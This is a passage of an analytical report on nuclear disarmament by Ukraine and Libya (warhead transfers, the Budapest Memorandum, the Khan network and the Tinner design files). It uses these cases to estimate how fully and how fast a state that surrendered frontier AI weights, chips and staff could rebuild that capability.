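The three governments kept two terms out of the published text. Ukraine agreed to finish the transfers by 1 June 1996, but feared how the Rada would react to such an early date. Russia agreed to pay for the uranium in the tactical warheads it had already taken, but worried that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. American officials suggested putting these commitments in private letters between the presidents. Kravchuk still had second thoughts two days before the signing. Clinton, on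 a short stop in Kyiv, warned him that backing out would seriously damage relations with the United States.

The Rada ratified START I without the conditions in February 1994 and approved joining the NPT in November. The November resolution again described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons, which Russia would not accept. Officials negotiated over a diplomatic note confirming that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state, and finished only hours before the ceremony in Budapest on 5 December 1994. There, Ukraine handed over its accession papers and signed the Budapest Memorandum on Security Assurances with the United States, Russia and Britain.

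### The payment

| What Ukraine received | From | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Russia | Low-enriched uranium equivalent to the HEU in the strategic warheads, less processing costs |
| Debt relief | Russia | $400–520 million off Ukraine's debts, for the HEU in the tactical warheads |
| Dismantling aid | United States | At least $175 million, for destroying missiles, silos and bombers |
| Security assurances | United States, Russia, Britain | Promises on borders, force and economic pressure |

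Russia's nuclear ministry lacked the cash to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million against a separate contract to buy uranium from old Soviet warheads. Ukraine also gained from better relations with the West. By March 1994 the United States planned to give Ukraine $700 million in disarmament and economic aid, and by the end of the decade Ukraine was among the largest recipients of American aid.

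Kostenko considers this a poor price and values the arsenal at more than $100 billion. Nobody could have paid that much, and Russia was the only lawful buyer. A fairer measure is the uranium's value as fuel, which is roughly what the agreement was meant to repay.

The agreement also spread the exchange over time. In the first ten months, Russia had to deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine had to hand over at least 200 warheads. They then drew up monthly schedules for the rest. If one stopped delivering, the other could stop too, so neither had to trust the other with much at once. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief nearly held up the last warheads, but the two countries settled it in time.

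The security assurances could not work this way because Ukraine would need them most after giving up its last warhead, when it would have nothing left to withhold.

### Counting the warheads out

The first 60 warheads went to Russia in March 1994, and the last two trains left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, one day before the secret deadline. Checking that Ukraine had disarmed was much easier than it had been in South Africa, because Russia had inherited the Soviet military's records of the warheads and Ukraine would have found it hard to hide any. According to Kostenko, only the Soviet General Staff had known the exact numbers, and his own commission sometimes had to rely on Western sources.

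Multiplying the public figures for missiles in Ukraine and warheads per missile gives 1,240 warheads, but a participant at a 2008 workshop of former negotiators put the true number of missile warheads at 1,272. A check based only on missiles would have missed the other 32, which may have been spares.

START I recorded how many missiles, silos and bombers Ukraine had and where they were, so the United States could check them more easily than warheads. Ukraine used American money to remove the missiles from their silos, destroy the silos and cut up most of the bombers. It transferred some bombers and SS-19 missiles to Russia in exchange for debt relief, and these transfers also counted as elimination. Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in October 2001.

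It was harder to know what Russia did with the warheads. Russia let Ukrainian experts monitor the dismantling, which its military regarded as almost unprecedented. But Kostenko, who visited a Russian plant in November 1992, says workers there destroyed only the casings of the tactical warheads. He says he later learned that the uranium and plutonium parts went into new Russian weapons. If so, Russia's arsenal gained from the deal, but Ukraine had still disarmed, and proving that required only showing that the warheads had left and not come back.

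### Assurances, not guarantees

A security guarantee commits one state to defend another, as the United States is committed to defend its NATO allies. An assurance is a weaker political promise. Ukraine asked for a treaty with guarantees, and the United States refused. James Baker, secretary of state under George H. W. Bush, feared other former Soviet states would ask for the same, and neither Bush nor Clinton wanted a treaty that would need the Senate's approval. Baker agreed only to restate promises the United States had already made elsewhere.

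Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance". Before the presidents signed the Trilateral Statement, American officials stated for the negotiating record that the word meant "assurance" in the English sense, and the Ukrainian and Russian delegations agreed. Ukraine's negotiators therefore knew they were getting an assurance rather than a guarantee, even if the Ukrainian text sounded stronger to the public.

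In the Budapest Memorandum, the three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and not to use economic pressure to make it serve their interests. They also repeated earlier promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three powers would seek immediate help for it from the UN Security Council. All the signatories would consult if anyone questioned whether one of them was keeping its promises.

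The memorandum set no penalty for breaking these promises. The Security Council clause did not cover an invasion with conventional weapons, and Russia could veto whatever the Council proposed. Ukraine nevertheless treated the memorandum as an international treaty, and Budjeryn argues that it is legally binding in an interview with Pankieiev, *Commitments to Ukraine in Budapest Memorandum are legally binding*. But the UN Charter already bound Russia not to seize its neighbour's land, so even a legally binding memorandum would have changed little unless it obliged another country to fight for Ukraine.

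### The breaches and the search for a guarantee

The memorandum did little in Ukraine's smaller disputes. In 2013 Russia used trade sanctions to discourage Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union, but Ukraine did not invoke the memorandum's clause on economic pressure.

In March 2014 Russian troops took over Crimea, and Russia annexed it. According to the Arms Control Association, the Russian foreign ministry argued that the assurances applied to Ukraine's legitimate government and not to those who had taken power after what it called a coup. This argument fails because the memorandum's promises were to Ukraine and covered its borders, whoever was in office. The United States and Britain took the matter to the Security Council, where Russia used its veto. They also called the consultations that the memorandum provided for, which Russia refused to attend. With that, they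 had done everything the text required of them. Russia went on to back a war in eastern Ukraine, and in February 2022 it invaded the rest of the country.

Ukraine is now asking for the kind of commitment it failed to get in 1994. At talks in Berlin on 19 November 2026, American envoys said that Donald Trump would consider an arrangement modelled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty. Under Article 5, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each decides whether to respond with force. An "Article 5-like" promise could be weaker still, because nobody has settled who would respond or how. American negotiators have privately ruled out putting troops or bases in Ukraine, according to *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had seen nothing on paper.

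Zoria reports in *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (2026) that the White House would put any guarantee to Congress, which administrations in the 1990s avoided, but wants one that is unlikely ever to be used. Germany, France and Britain have backed legally binding guarantees and a multinational force after a ceasefire, according to UNITED24 Media's *European Leaders Back Multinational Force and Binding Security Guarantees for Ukraine*. Russia opposes the guarantees and may not accept a peace deal that includes a promise strong enough to satisfy Ukraine.

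### Was it a mistake?

Bivings writes that it is difficult to imagine Russia invading a Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Russia may even have attacked Ukraine with some of the weapons Ukraine handed over. Clinton said in 2023 that he regretted persuading Ukraine to disarm. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026, the memorandum's anniversary, he wrote that Ukraine had kept its side of the agreement and had every right to expect the others to keep theirs.

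Budjeryn replies that a Ukraine that had kept the bomb would be a different country from today's Ukraine, because it would have spent the 1990s in economic collapse, without Western aid, and in open conflict with Russia over the weapons. Budjeryn and Bunn think Russia might have used force to stop Ukraine from taking control of them, and that Ukraine might not be independent today if it had tried. Nobody can test this, but the most dangerous period would have come before Ukraine had a working deterrent.

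Kostenko's narrower complaint is that Ukraine should have eliminated only the share of weapons that START I required and traded the rest for firm guarantees, such as NATO membership. He says that the American defence secretary, Les Aspin, came to Kyiv in June 1993 ready to work with Ukraine on those terms. In Pifer's account of the same visit, Aspin urged Ukraine to take the warheads off its newest missiles. A month later, American officials firmly rejected a treaty on guarantees. Pifer and Kostenko both had a stake in the outcome, since Pifer helped negotiate the deal and Kostenko led Ukraine's delegation until Kravchuk removed him. NATO did not invite even Poland to join until 1997, so it is hard to believe it would have admitted Ukraine in 1994. Waiting would also have weakened Ukraine's position, because the warheads were wearing out.

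Ukraine probably could not have kept a lasting arsenal, and little evidence suggests that it could have traded the warheads for a real security guarantee. It might have held out for more money, or for a memorandum that at least said what would follow a breach. Pifer says that neither American nor Ukrainian officials foresaw what Russia would do, and that the talks might have gone very differently if Kyiv had seriously expected an invasion. He has also argued that the West should have done more for Ukraine after 2014, and that this failure may lead the next country to demand much firmer commitments before it disarms.

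## What did Libya hand over, and what could not be recovered?

Libya gave up a weapons programme that had never enriched any uranium. It had bought most of its equipment abroad and could not yet use it, so the United States and Britain could take it away. Information was harder to remove. Libya surrendered its copy of a warhead design, but its suppliers had better designs on their computers, and investigators never learned who else had copies.

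### What Libya had bought

Libya had been a member of the NPT since 1975, and its Soviet-built research reactor was under IAEA safeguards. The agency knew nothing of the enrichment programme until Libya announced it.

Libya's main supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for the European enrichment company URENCO in the 1970s and later ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory. He sold centrifuge technology through a private network of middlemen and workshops. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), its fullest account of the programme, lists 13 countries that the network had parts made in or shipped from.

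Khan first offered Libya centrifuges in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked the people and industry to use them. Khan and Libya reached an agreement in 1991, and Libya received some drawings and parts before a United Nations embargo interrupted the deal. Libya went back to Khan in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an early design and parts for 200 more.

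Libyan technicians got a single centrifuge to work by October 2000. They then began to build three cascades of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges, connected so that each stage enriches the uranium a little further. According to the IAEA, none of the cascades was complete by April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* (2006) counts the smallest as fully installed. Libya had never put uranium through any of them.

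Libya also wanted a much larger plant. In September 2000 it received two centrifuges of a more advanced design and ordered 5,000 like them, then raised the order to 10,000. Parts began arriving in bulk in December 2002, but they included no rotors. The rotor is the tube that spins the gas, and a centrifuge can't enrich anything without one.

The plant would also have needed uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Libya had 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, in principle enough for well over a hundred bombs of the South African type, but it could not turn the concentrate into gas. It had bought about two tonnes of the gas through Khan's network, containing about 1,350 kilograms of uranium. If that was natural uranium, it held less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, well short of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Libya had also asked the network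 about buying 20 tonnes, which could have yielded about two significant quantities, but it never received them.

In late 2001 or early 2002, Khan's network supplied Libya with documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, describes them as a nearly complete set of blueprints and instructions for a missile warhead that China tested in 1966. Pakistan had obtained the design in the early 1980s. Albright thinks Khan used it to attract buyers for his centrifuges, which cost far more. Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had not assessed whether the design was credible, because nobody in the country was competent to do so.

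Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited Libya at the end of December 2003 and judged that it was still three to seven years from a weapon. Libya could not make rotors or uranium gas, so even building a weapon in seven years would have depended on the network continuing to deliver them.

### Nine months of secret talks

In March 2003, the month the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, Libyan officials approached Britain and offered to discuss their weapons programmes. The three governments negotiated in secret. In October and early December, Libya let American and British intelligence experts tour dozens of sites. The experts found more nuclear work than they had expected, along with a stock of mustard agent, a chemical weapon.

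Libya was still importing centrifuge parts while it negotiated. On 3 October 2003 Western governments stopped the *BBC China*, a German freighter on its way from Dubai. According to the Swiss Federal Criminal Court (2012), which tried some of the suppliers, the ship carried falsely declared parts for 2,208 centrifuges. Officials seized most of the parts in an Italian port, but the ship then delivered the ones they had missed to Libya.

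On 19 December Libya's foreign ministry announced that the country would dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya also promised to give up its longer-range missiles, accept immediate inspections and sign the Additional Protocol. The next day a Libyan delegation told ElBaradei that Libya had spent more than ten years trying to develop enrichment and had not yet built an industrial plant.

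### Removing the equipment and checking the story

The United States took the most sensitive items first. On 22 January 2004 it flew the warhead documents out of Libya, and a few days later it airlifted about 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of papers and equipment to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, site of a large nuclear laboratory. The cargo included the uranium gas, the two advanced centrifuges and some missile components. In March at least 1,000 more tons of centrifuge and missile parts left the country.

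Russia removed 17 kilograms of unused HEU fuel that it had supplied for the research reactor in the 1980s. The fuel was 80 per cent uranium-235, so it contained nearly 14 kilograms of that isotope, a little over half a significant quantity. It was closer to bomb material than anything the secret programme had produced.

Removing the equipment did not show that Libya had declared everything. To check, IAEA inspectors compared what Libya told them with shipping papers, payments, environmental samples and the accounts of people in Khan's network. They could not draw up a uranium balance like the one in South Africa, because Libya had no enrichment plant with years of production to reconstruct. Libya gave them more access than its agreements required.

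Some of the equipment carried particles of enriched uranium, including HEU. Such particles could be evidence of secret enrichment, but Libya said they had come with the imported parts. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA some of its own centrifuge components. The agency's laboratory analysed samples from them, and the results supported Libya's explanation.

Libya's first account of its programme left out the early meetings with Khan, which Libya described in detail only after members of his network had told the IAEA about them. It also omitted designs from the 1980s for a small plant that could have separated about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Libya later produced two boxes of these designs on microfiche, but the numbering on the boxes suggested that others were missing, and the designs left out some of the most sensitive parts. Inspectors found no sign that Libya had started to build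 the plant.

In *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, a report for the Arms Control Association, Crail notes that the omissions did not suggest Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability. Still, an inspector who relied on Libya's declaration would have missed them. The agency got much of the missing history from the sellers.

In 2008 the IAEA concluded that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with its findings. The agency uses this phrase when it has no credible evidence against a statement but not enough information to confirm it. It called Libya's account of the centrifuge order "consistent", a stronger term for statements that fit all the information it has. The agency could not reconstruct some parts of the programme and never identified the origin of the uranium gas. It still considered the issues it had reported to its board no longer outstanding, and it moved to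 routine inspections.

### Paying in stages

In September 2003, before Libya's announcement, the Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed over Libya's involvement in the bombing of two airliners. Libya had accepted responsibility and agreed to pay compensation. American sanctions remained. When Libya made its announcement, President George W. Bush said that its good faith "will be returned" and offered the prospect of better relations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program*, a senior American official said there had been no specific discussion of lifting sanctions.

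Libya therefore gave up most of the equipment before the United States rewarded it. In September 2004, Bush lifted restrictions on trade and travel and released $1.3 billion in frozen assets. The United States took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in June 2006. Two years later, Condoleezza Rice became the first American secretary of state to visit Tripoli since 1953.

By 2006 the United States had also committed about $34 million to the disarmament, most of it for destroying chemical weapons. It could hardly confiscate what former weapons scientists knew, so about $2.5 million went towards retraining them for other work.

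This order suited the United States better than Libya. Libya had little left to withhold by the time it received most of its rewards, whereas Ukraine had exchanged its warheads for fuel month by month. Ludovica Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center in 2023, says the Libyans were already frustrated by late 2004. Sanctions were ending slowly, and the weapons and security assurances they had expected did not arrive.

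### Why Gaddafi agreed

The Bush administration argued that the invasion of Iraq had helped change Muammar Gaddafi's mind. In April 2003 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, said Iraq's fate showed that Libya's pursuit of such weapons might have serious consequences. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, instead credited six or seven years of diplomacy. Others pointed to the economy, since decades of sanctions had held back Libya's oil exports and kept out foreign investment.

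Fear of invasion can't be the whole explanation, because Libya reportedly offered to give up its weapons programmes in 1992 and again in 1999. But these offers don't prove that diplomacy alone would have worked, because Libya placed its largest centrifuge order after the second offer. It may have wanted a bomb or something valuable to trade away, or it may not have decided.

Libya had been negotiating for about seven months when Western governments stopped the *BBC China*. The Swiss criminal court wrote that the seizure prompted Libya's decision, but an American intelligence official told reporters that it had not set the decision in motion. The seizure could still have made Libya more candid, because Libya would have found it hard to claim that its programme was small after just losing a shipload of centrifuge parts.

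Castelli places more weight on changes inside Libya. In her account, Gaddafi had come to see his interests differently, and mismanagement and weak institutions had kept the programme from succeeding despite plenty of money and foreign help. This fits the physical evidence well. After two decades Libya had not enriched any uranium itself, and the programme was worth more as something to trade than as a route to a weapon. Iraq probably affected the timing. The motives are hard to separate further because they all favoured a deal in 2003.

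### Did the 2011 intervention break the bargain?

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and he used the army against them. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft then attacked his forces for seven months, until rebels captured and killed him in October.

Many Libyan officials saw this as a betrayal. During the war, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told Russian television that the lesson was to be strong and never trust NATO. Castelli groups Libya with Ukraine as a case in which a state took a risk by disarming and others let it down.

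The United States kept its public promises to lift sanctions on Libya and restore diplomatic relations, though slowly. Neither it nor Britain publicly promised to defend Gaddafi or to stay out of a future civil war. Libya got even less in writing than Ukraine, which at least had Russia's promise not to attack it. It can still be argued that Gaddafi could reasonably have taken normal relations to mean that the same governments would not help to overthrow him, since he otherwise had much less reason to disarm.

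The intervention does not seem to have breached the stated bargain, but that would do little to reassure another leader in Gaddafi's position. Iran and North Korea concluded that giving up a weapons programme is dangerous.

It is less clear that the programme would have saved Gaddafi. By ElBaradei's estimate, counted from the end of 2003, Libya would have had a bomb between late 2006 and late 2010, before the 2011 uprising, but only if its purchases had continued. Western agencies were already intercepting shipments, and Albright reports that the CIA had recruited some of Khan's suppliers, most likely in 2003. If Libya had refused the deal, it might have spent those years under sanctions, with centrifuge casings but without the parts to complete the machines.

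### The suppliers in South Africa

Part of Libya's planned enrichment plant came from South Africa, which had given up its own bombs a decade earlier. South Africa prosecuted Gerhard Wisser, a German citizen, and Daniel Geiges, a Swiss citizen. According to the IAEA, Wisser was managing director of Krisch Engineering and Geiges was its design director. A second company, Tradefin Engineering, did much of the manufacturing.

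The two companies were to supply the systems that would connect Libya's centrifuges into a working plant. The Mail & Guardian (2006) lists units to feed in the uranium gas and draw off the product and waste, the piping between machines, and the control systems. The plan was to ship all this through Mozambique, and the network drew up a fake contract for water-treatment plants in Jordan to disguise it.

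Tradefin was also meant to make the centrifuges' rotors, the cylinders that spin inside them, and the network smuggled in a special machine to make them. When the company abandoned that work, the machine went back to Dubai. American investigators eventually found it in Libya. Libya never received the rotors, perhaps because they are among the hardest parts to make.

On 4 September 2007, Wisser pleaded guilty to seven charges in the Pretoria High Court (National Prosecuting Authority, 2007). Three concerned Libya. He had imported and re-exported the machine, manufactured systems for the centrifuge plant between 1999 and 2003, and tried to export them. The other four concerned equipment he had supplied to Pakistan in the 1990s. The court gave him three years of correctional supervision and suspended all his prison terms. He agreed to forfeit €2.8 million and 6 million rand, and to cooperate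 with the authorities.

Geiges, who was gravely ill with cancer, pleaded guilty the following February and received a 13-year suspended sentence, Expatica (2008) reported. These were light penalties for helping to equip a secret bomb programme, but the investigation did keep the equipment from leaving South Africa. An enrichment plant is hard to move unnoticed because it needs factories, freight companies and false customs papers, whereas someone could carry the network's designs on a disk.

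### The Tinner files

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco had also worked for Khan. Their indictment described test equipment for cascades of 9 and 19 centrifuges and controls for a cascade of 64, the same sizes as the three cascades Libya tried to build. The Tinners also trained technicians, equipped a centrifuge-parts factory in Malaysia and redrew centrifuge blueprints for manufacturers.

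Swiss prosecutors opened an investigation in October 2004 and seized many computer files and documents. Albright puts the files at more than 1,000 megabytes and says they were encrypted and hard to decipher. They contained designs for nuclear weapons that were smaller and more sophisticated than the one in Libya and could fit on the missiles that Iran and North Korea were developing. According to Albright, Pakistani officials were shocked to realise that the designs must have come from their own arsenal. Pakistan publicly denied that any foreigner had access to its designs, and Khan denied being the source.

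The United States wanted Switzerland to hand over the files or destroy them. It also wanted to keep the Tinners' work for American intelligence out of court, according to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2010). On 14 November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of everything prosecutors had seized from the family, including all copies. Federal police carried out the order under IAEA supervision and destroyed the last items on 6 June 2008.

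On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case came across 39 binders of surviving copies in his own office's archive, some with information on building nuclear weapons. The Swiss Parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), an annual report by its oversight committees, traces the binders to 2006, when the police were copying their final report and its attachments for their own use and asked whether the prosecutor's office would like a set as well. An administrator accepted without telling the prosecutor. The office put the binders in the archive because it was short of space, and then forgot about them. The destruction order also missed other copies, which had reached the courts through the Tinners' appeals.

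Switzerland wanted to get rid of these files, controlled the buildings they were in, and could order its own officials to search, but it still missed some copies on its first attempt. The parliamentary investigators said the official in charge should have traced where staff had created, copied, sent and stored each set. That might have worked inside the Swiss government, which had records of its own paperwork, but nobody had such records for Khan's network.

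The Swiss government destroyed the remaining weapons papers in 2013, once the Tinners' convictions were final. In 2009 it had counted 103 pages on bomb design, but the Swiss Federal Council's *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013) mentions only 58 pages on making nuclear weapons and does not explain the difference. The government announced that no documents covered by its orders remained in Switzerland, but it could not confirm that none remained elsewhere.

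Crail writes in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the advanced design had reportedly also turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. The Tinners refused to say where the designs were. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received them, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them. The IAEA's 2008 report called it "a matter of serious concern" that so much of the network's information, including weapon designs, existed in electronic form. Authorities would face the same difficulty in recovering copies of a model's weights if they did not know who had them.

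Destroying the Swiss files may have made the other copies harder to find. Investigators lost the original disks, which might have shown when the Tinners received the designs and whether they had passed them on. The Swiss Parliament's inquiry report, *Affaire Tinner* (2009), found the destruction of all the evidence disproportionate. The United States had suggested moving the weapon designs to a country allowed to possess them, with access for Swiss prosecutors, but the Swiss government never considered the offer. The case ended in 2012 with a plea bargain. Urs and Marco Tinner were sentenced to 50 and 41 months, which they had already served in custody, and their father received a suspended sentence.

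### A design is not a bomb

Libya's rollback succeeded even though nobody could take the weapon designs out of circulation. Producing or obtaining fissile material is harder than designing a weapon, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Did rogue network leak nuclear bomb design?* pointed out when the Tinner files became public. Libya, for example, had a warhead design for about two years before it disarmed, and the IAEA found no sign that anyone had worked on it.

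Even if Libya had secretly kept a copy of every file the Tinners had, it would have had no centrifuges after 2004 to enrich uranium for a bomb. To start again, it would have had to buy thousands of precision parts abroad, find a new source of uranium gas and build a plant, all while inspectors worked in the country and foreign intelligence agencies watched its suppliers.

The designs could be much more useful to a state that already had fissile material. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006 that many Western scientists considered a failure, and a proven compact design might have saved it years of work. The leak therefore hurt non-proliferation, but the danger came mainly from states that could already make plutonium or HEU, and inspectors could still look for the plants and the material. By contrast, someone with a stray copy of an AI model's weights would need only enough chips to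 run it.

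## What would a state have to give up to lose frontier AI, and how fast could it rebuild?

Running a frontier model takes weights, chips and a few engineers. Building one also takes algorithms, training data and a much larger team. Libya lost its route to a bomb when the United States took away its enrichment equipment, but a state that had lost every means of building a new AI model could go on using the one it had, as long as it had chips to run it. In this respect AI is easier to control than a finished bomb, which no longer depends on an enrichment plant.

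| Component | What surrender would mean | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Deleting every copy, including backups and any that contractors hold | A bomb in what they can do, a bomb design in how they spread | Minutes to hours from a hidden copy; weeks to months by retraining |
| AI chips | Handing them over, destroying them or opening them to inspectors | Enrichment plants | Days if the state can rent chips abroad; years if it has to make its own |
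| Algorithms and data | Deleting training code and datasets, and stopping research | Weapon designs and production records | Hours from a hidden copy or public source; perhaps months or years for unpublished methods |
| People | Moving researchers to other work and keeping them there | Bomb designers and machinists | Weeks to rehire them; years to train replacements |

These times are rough and assume that nobody intervenes. Of the components of frontier AI, chips have the closest nuclear counterpart, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that only a handful of companies, such as TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung, make the most advanced chips.

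Algorithms are harder to surrender, since a researcher can remember an important training method or write it on a page. Data falls in between. Much of it is public text that anyone can collect again, but developers also build large sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring, which a rival would need time to reproduce.

### How large is a copy, and what does it take to run one?

The one-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model contains 10<sup>12</sup> bytes of eight bits each. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second would move it in

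8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> bits per second = 800 seconds

This is about 13 minutes. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, that anyone can download Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion weights from the French company Mistral.

The leading open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights, is larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Storing each weight in fewer bits makes the file smaller but can make the model less accurate. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, labels the model as 8-bit, which implies about 2.8 terabytes.

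| Bits per weight | File size | Time over a 10-gigabit link | H100 chips needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes | 70 |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 37 minutes | 35 |
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 19 minutes | 18 |

The last column matters because a model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' own fast memory. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory. Kimi uses only about 104 billion of its weights at each step, which saves a lot of calculation, but the next step may need different ones, so the chips have to hold them all. They also need some memory for the calculations themselves.

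A server usually contains eight such chips, so three servers could hold the 4-bit version. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one eight-chip server would be enough. This is more hardware than a home computer has, but it would fit in a cupboard with enough power and cooling.

A state with one hidden server would have only part of the capability it had before. It could ask the model hard questions and run a few long tasks at once. To run tens of thousands of copies as researchers or hackers, it would need far more chips and a building to put them in.

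### Can a country forget how to build a bomb?

A state that kept its fissile material could rearm within weeks, but only if skilled people were ready to do the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that such people are harder to replace than documents.

People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, and therefore copy it. They learn tacit knowledge through practice and from colleagues, and have never fully written it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if bomb design stopped and the last experienced designers retired without training anyone, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. A state that wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original work, even if it still had the old drawings.

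Their evidence, which MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reprints, starts with the first bomb. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. By the end of the war, Los Alamos had around 3,000 technical staff. The physicists already understood most of the nuclear physics in 1943. Much of what remained was practical, such as how to mould plutonium, cast explosives without bubbles, and set them off simultaneously from every side.

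Later programmes had trouble even when copying a working bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain took five years, though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and its engineers filled gaps in the explosives with adhesive tape. Pakistan received a tested Chinese design, reportedly the one that Khan later sold to Libya, and still needed several years to master it.

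American nuclear weapon designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer took five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design but found he could not write the knowledge down. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers.

These designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests and argued that only testing could keep their judgement sound, so they had a reason to stress its importance. But neither the colleagues who favoured the ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied that tacit knowledge mattered.

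A bigger problem is that nearly every programme had to make its own fissile material as well as design a bomb. The four or five years cover both jobs, and MacKenzie accepts that nobody can say how long the design would have taken alone. The exception is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's files and the national stock of material. Its first two bombs failed the following spring, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of core, so its failures show that inventing a bomb is hard and are weaker evidence about copying one.

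Other evidence suggests that designing a bomb takes less tacit knowledge than making one. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked. In the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, but they worked on paper and never had to cast or machine anything.

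Iraq was a better test of manufacturing. It searched the scientific literature thoroughly and bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, yet after about fifteen years of work it had not built a bomb by 1991. Israel had delayed the programme by bombing a reactor in 1981, but a shortage of skilled people held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design.

The need for tacit knowledge therefore seems to add years to a programme that starts with little, and a shorter but unknown time to one that already has fissile material. It probably matters least for a simple gun-type bomb. South Africa, which kept enough unused HEU for about four such bombs, would be set back less by lost skill than a state that relied on compact missile warheads. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat lost skill as "friction" that slows rearmament, but they put control of fissile material first. They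 think the two together would give other states a fair chance of noticing a revived programme before it finished.

### How quickly could a state get frontier AI back?

A state that secretly kept its model's weights and enough chips to run them could restore the model as fast as it could move the weights onto the chips. Other governments would have no time to respond, even if they detected the breach at once. A state with no copy would have to download a public model or train a new one.

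| Starting point | What remains to be done | Approximate breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| HEU metal, with parts and staff ready | Shape the metal and assemble the bomb | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Some imported equipment and little expertise, as in Libya | Finish the plant, enrich uranium, build a bomb | 3 to 7 years, by ElBaradei's estimate |
| A new national bomb programme | Everything | 3 to 10 years in past cases |
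| Hidden weights and enough chips | Load the file | Minutes to hours |
| No weights, but a few servers | Download a public model | Hours, for abilities some months old |
| No weights, but thousands of chips, code and data | Retrain | Weeks to months |
| No chips | Buy, rent, smuggle or make them | Depends on who will supply them |

The second AI route is open to everyone. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far downloadable models lag behind proprietary ones. For each release, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, with no stronger open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

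Other measurements give similar figures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's figure of about four months for the average lag, and calculates 4.4 months from data on how long a task each model can complete. The gap is wider in hacking and cyber defence, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model six to seven months behind the proprietary frontier. These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the true frontier is larger.

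As long as developers publish their weights, a state that deleted every copy of its best model could replace it the same day with one a few months older. The state would lose more than those few months only if governments stopped new releases everywhere. Even then, governments could not recall the files that people had already downloaded, just as Switzerland could not recall the bomb designs that the Tinners may have passed on. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

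### What would retraining cost?

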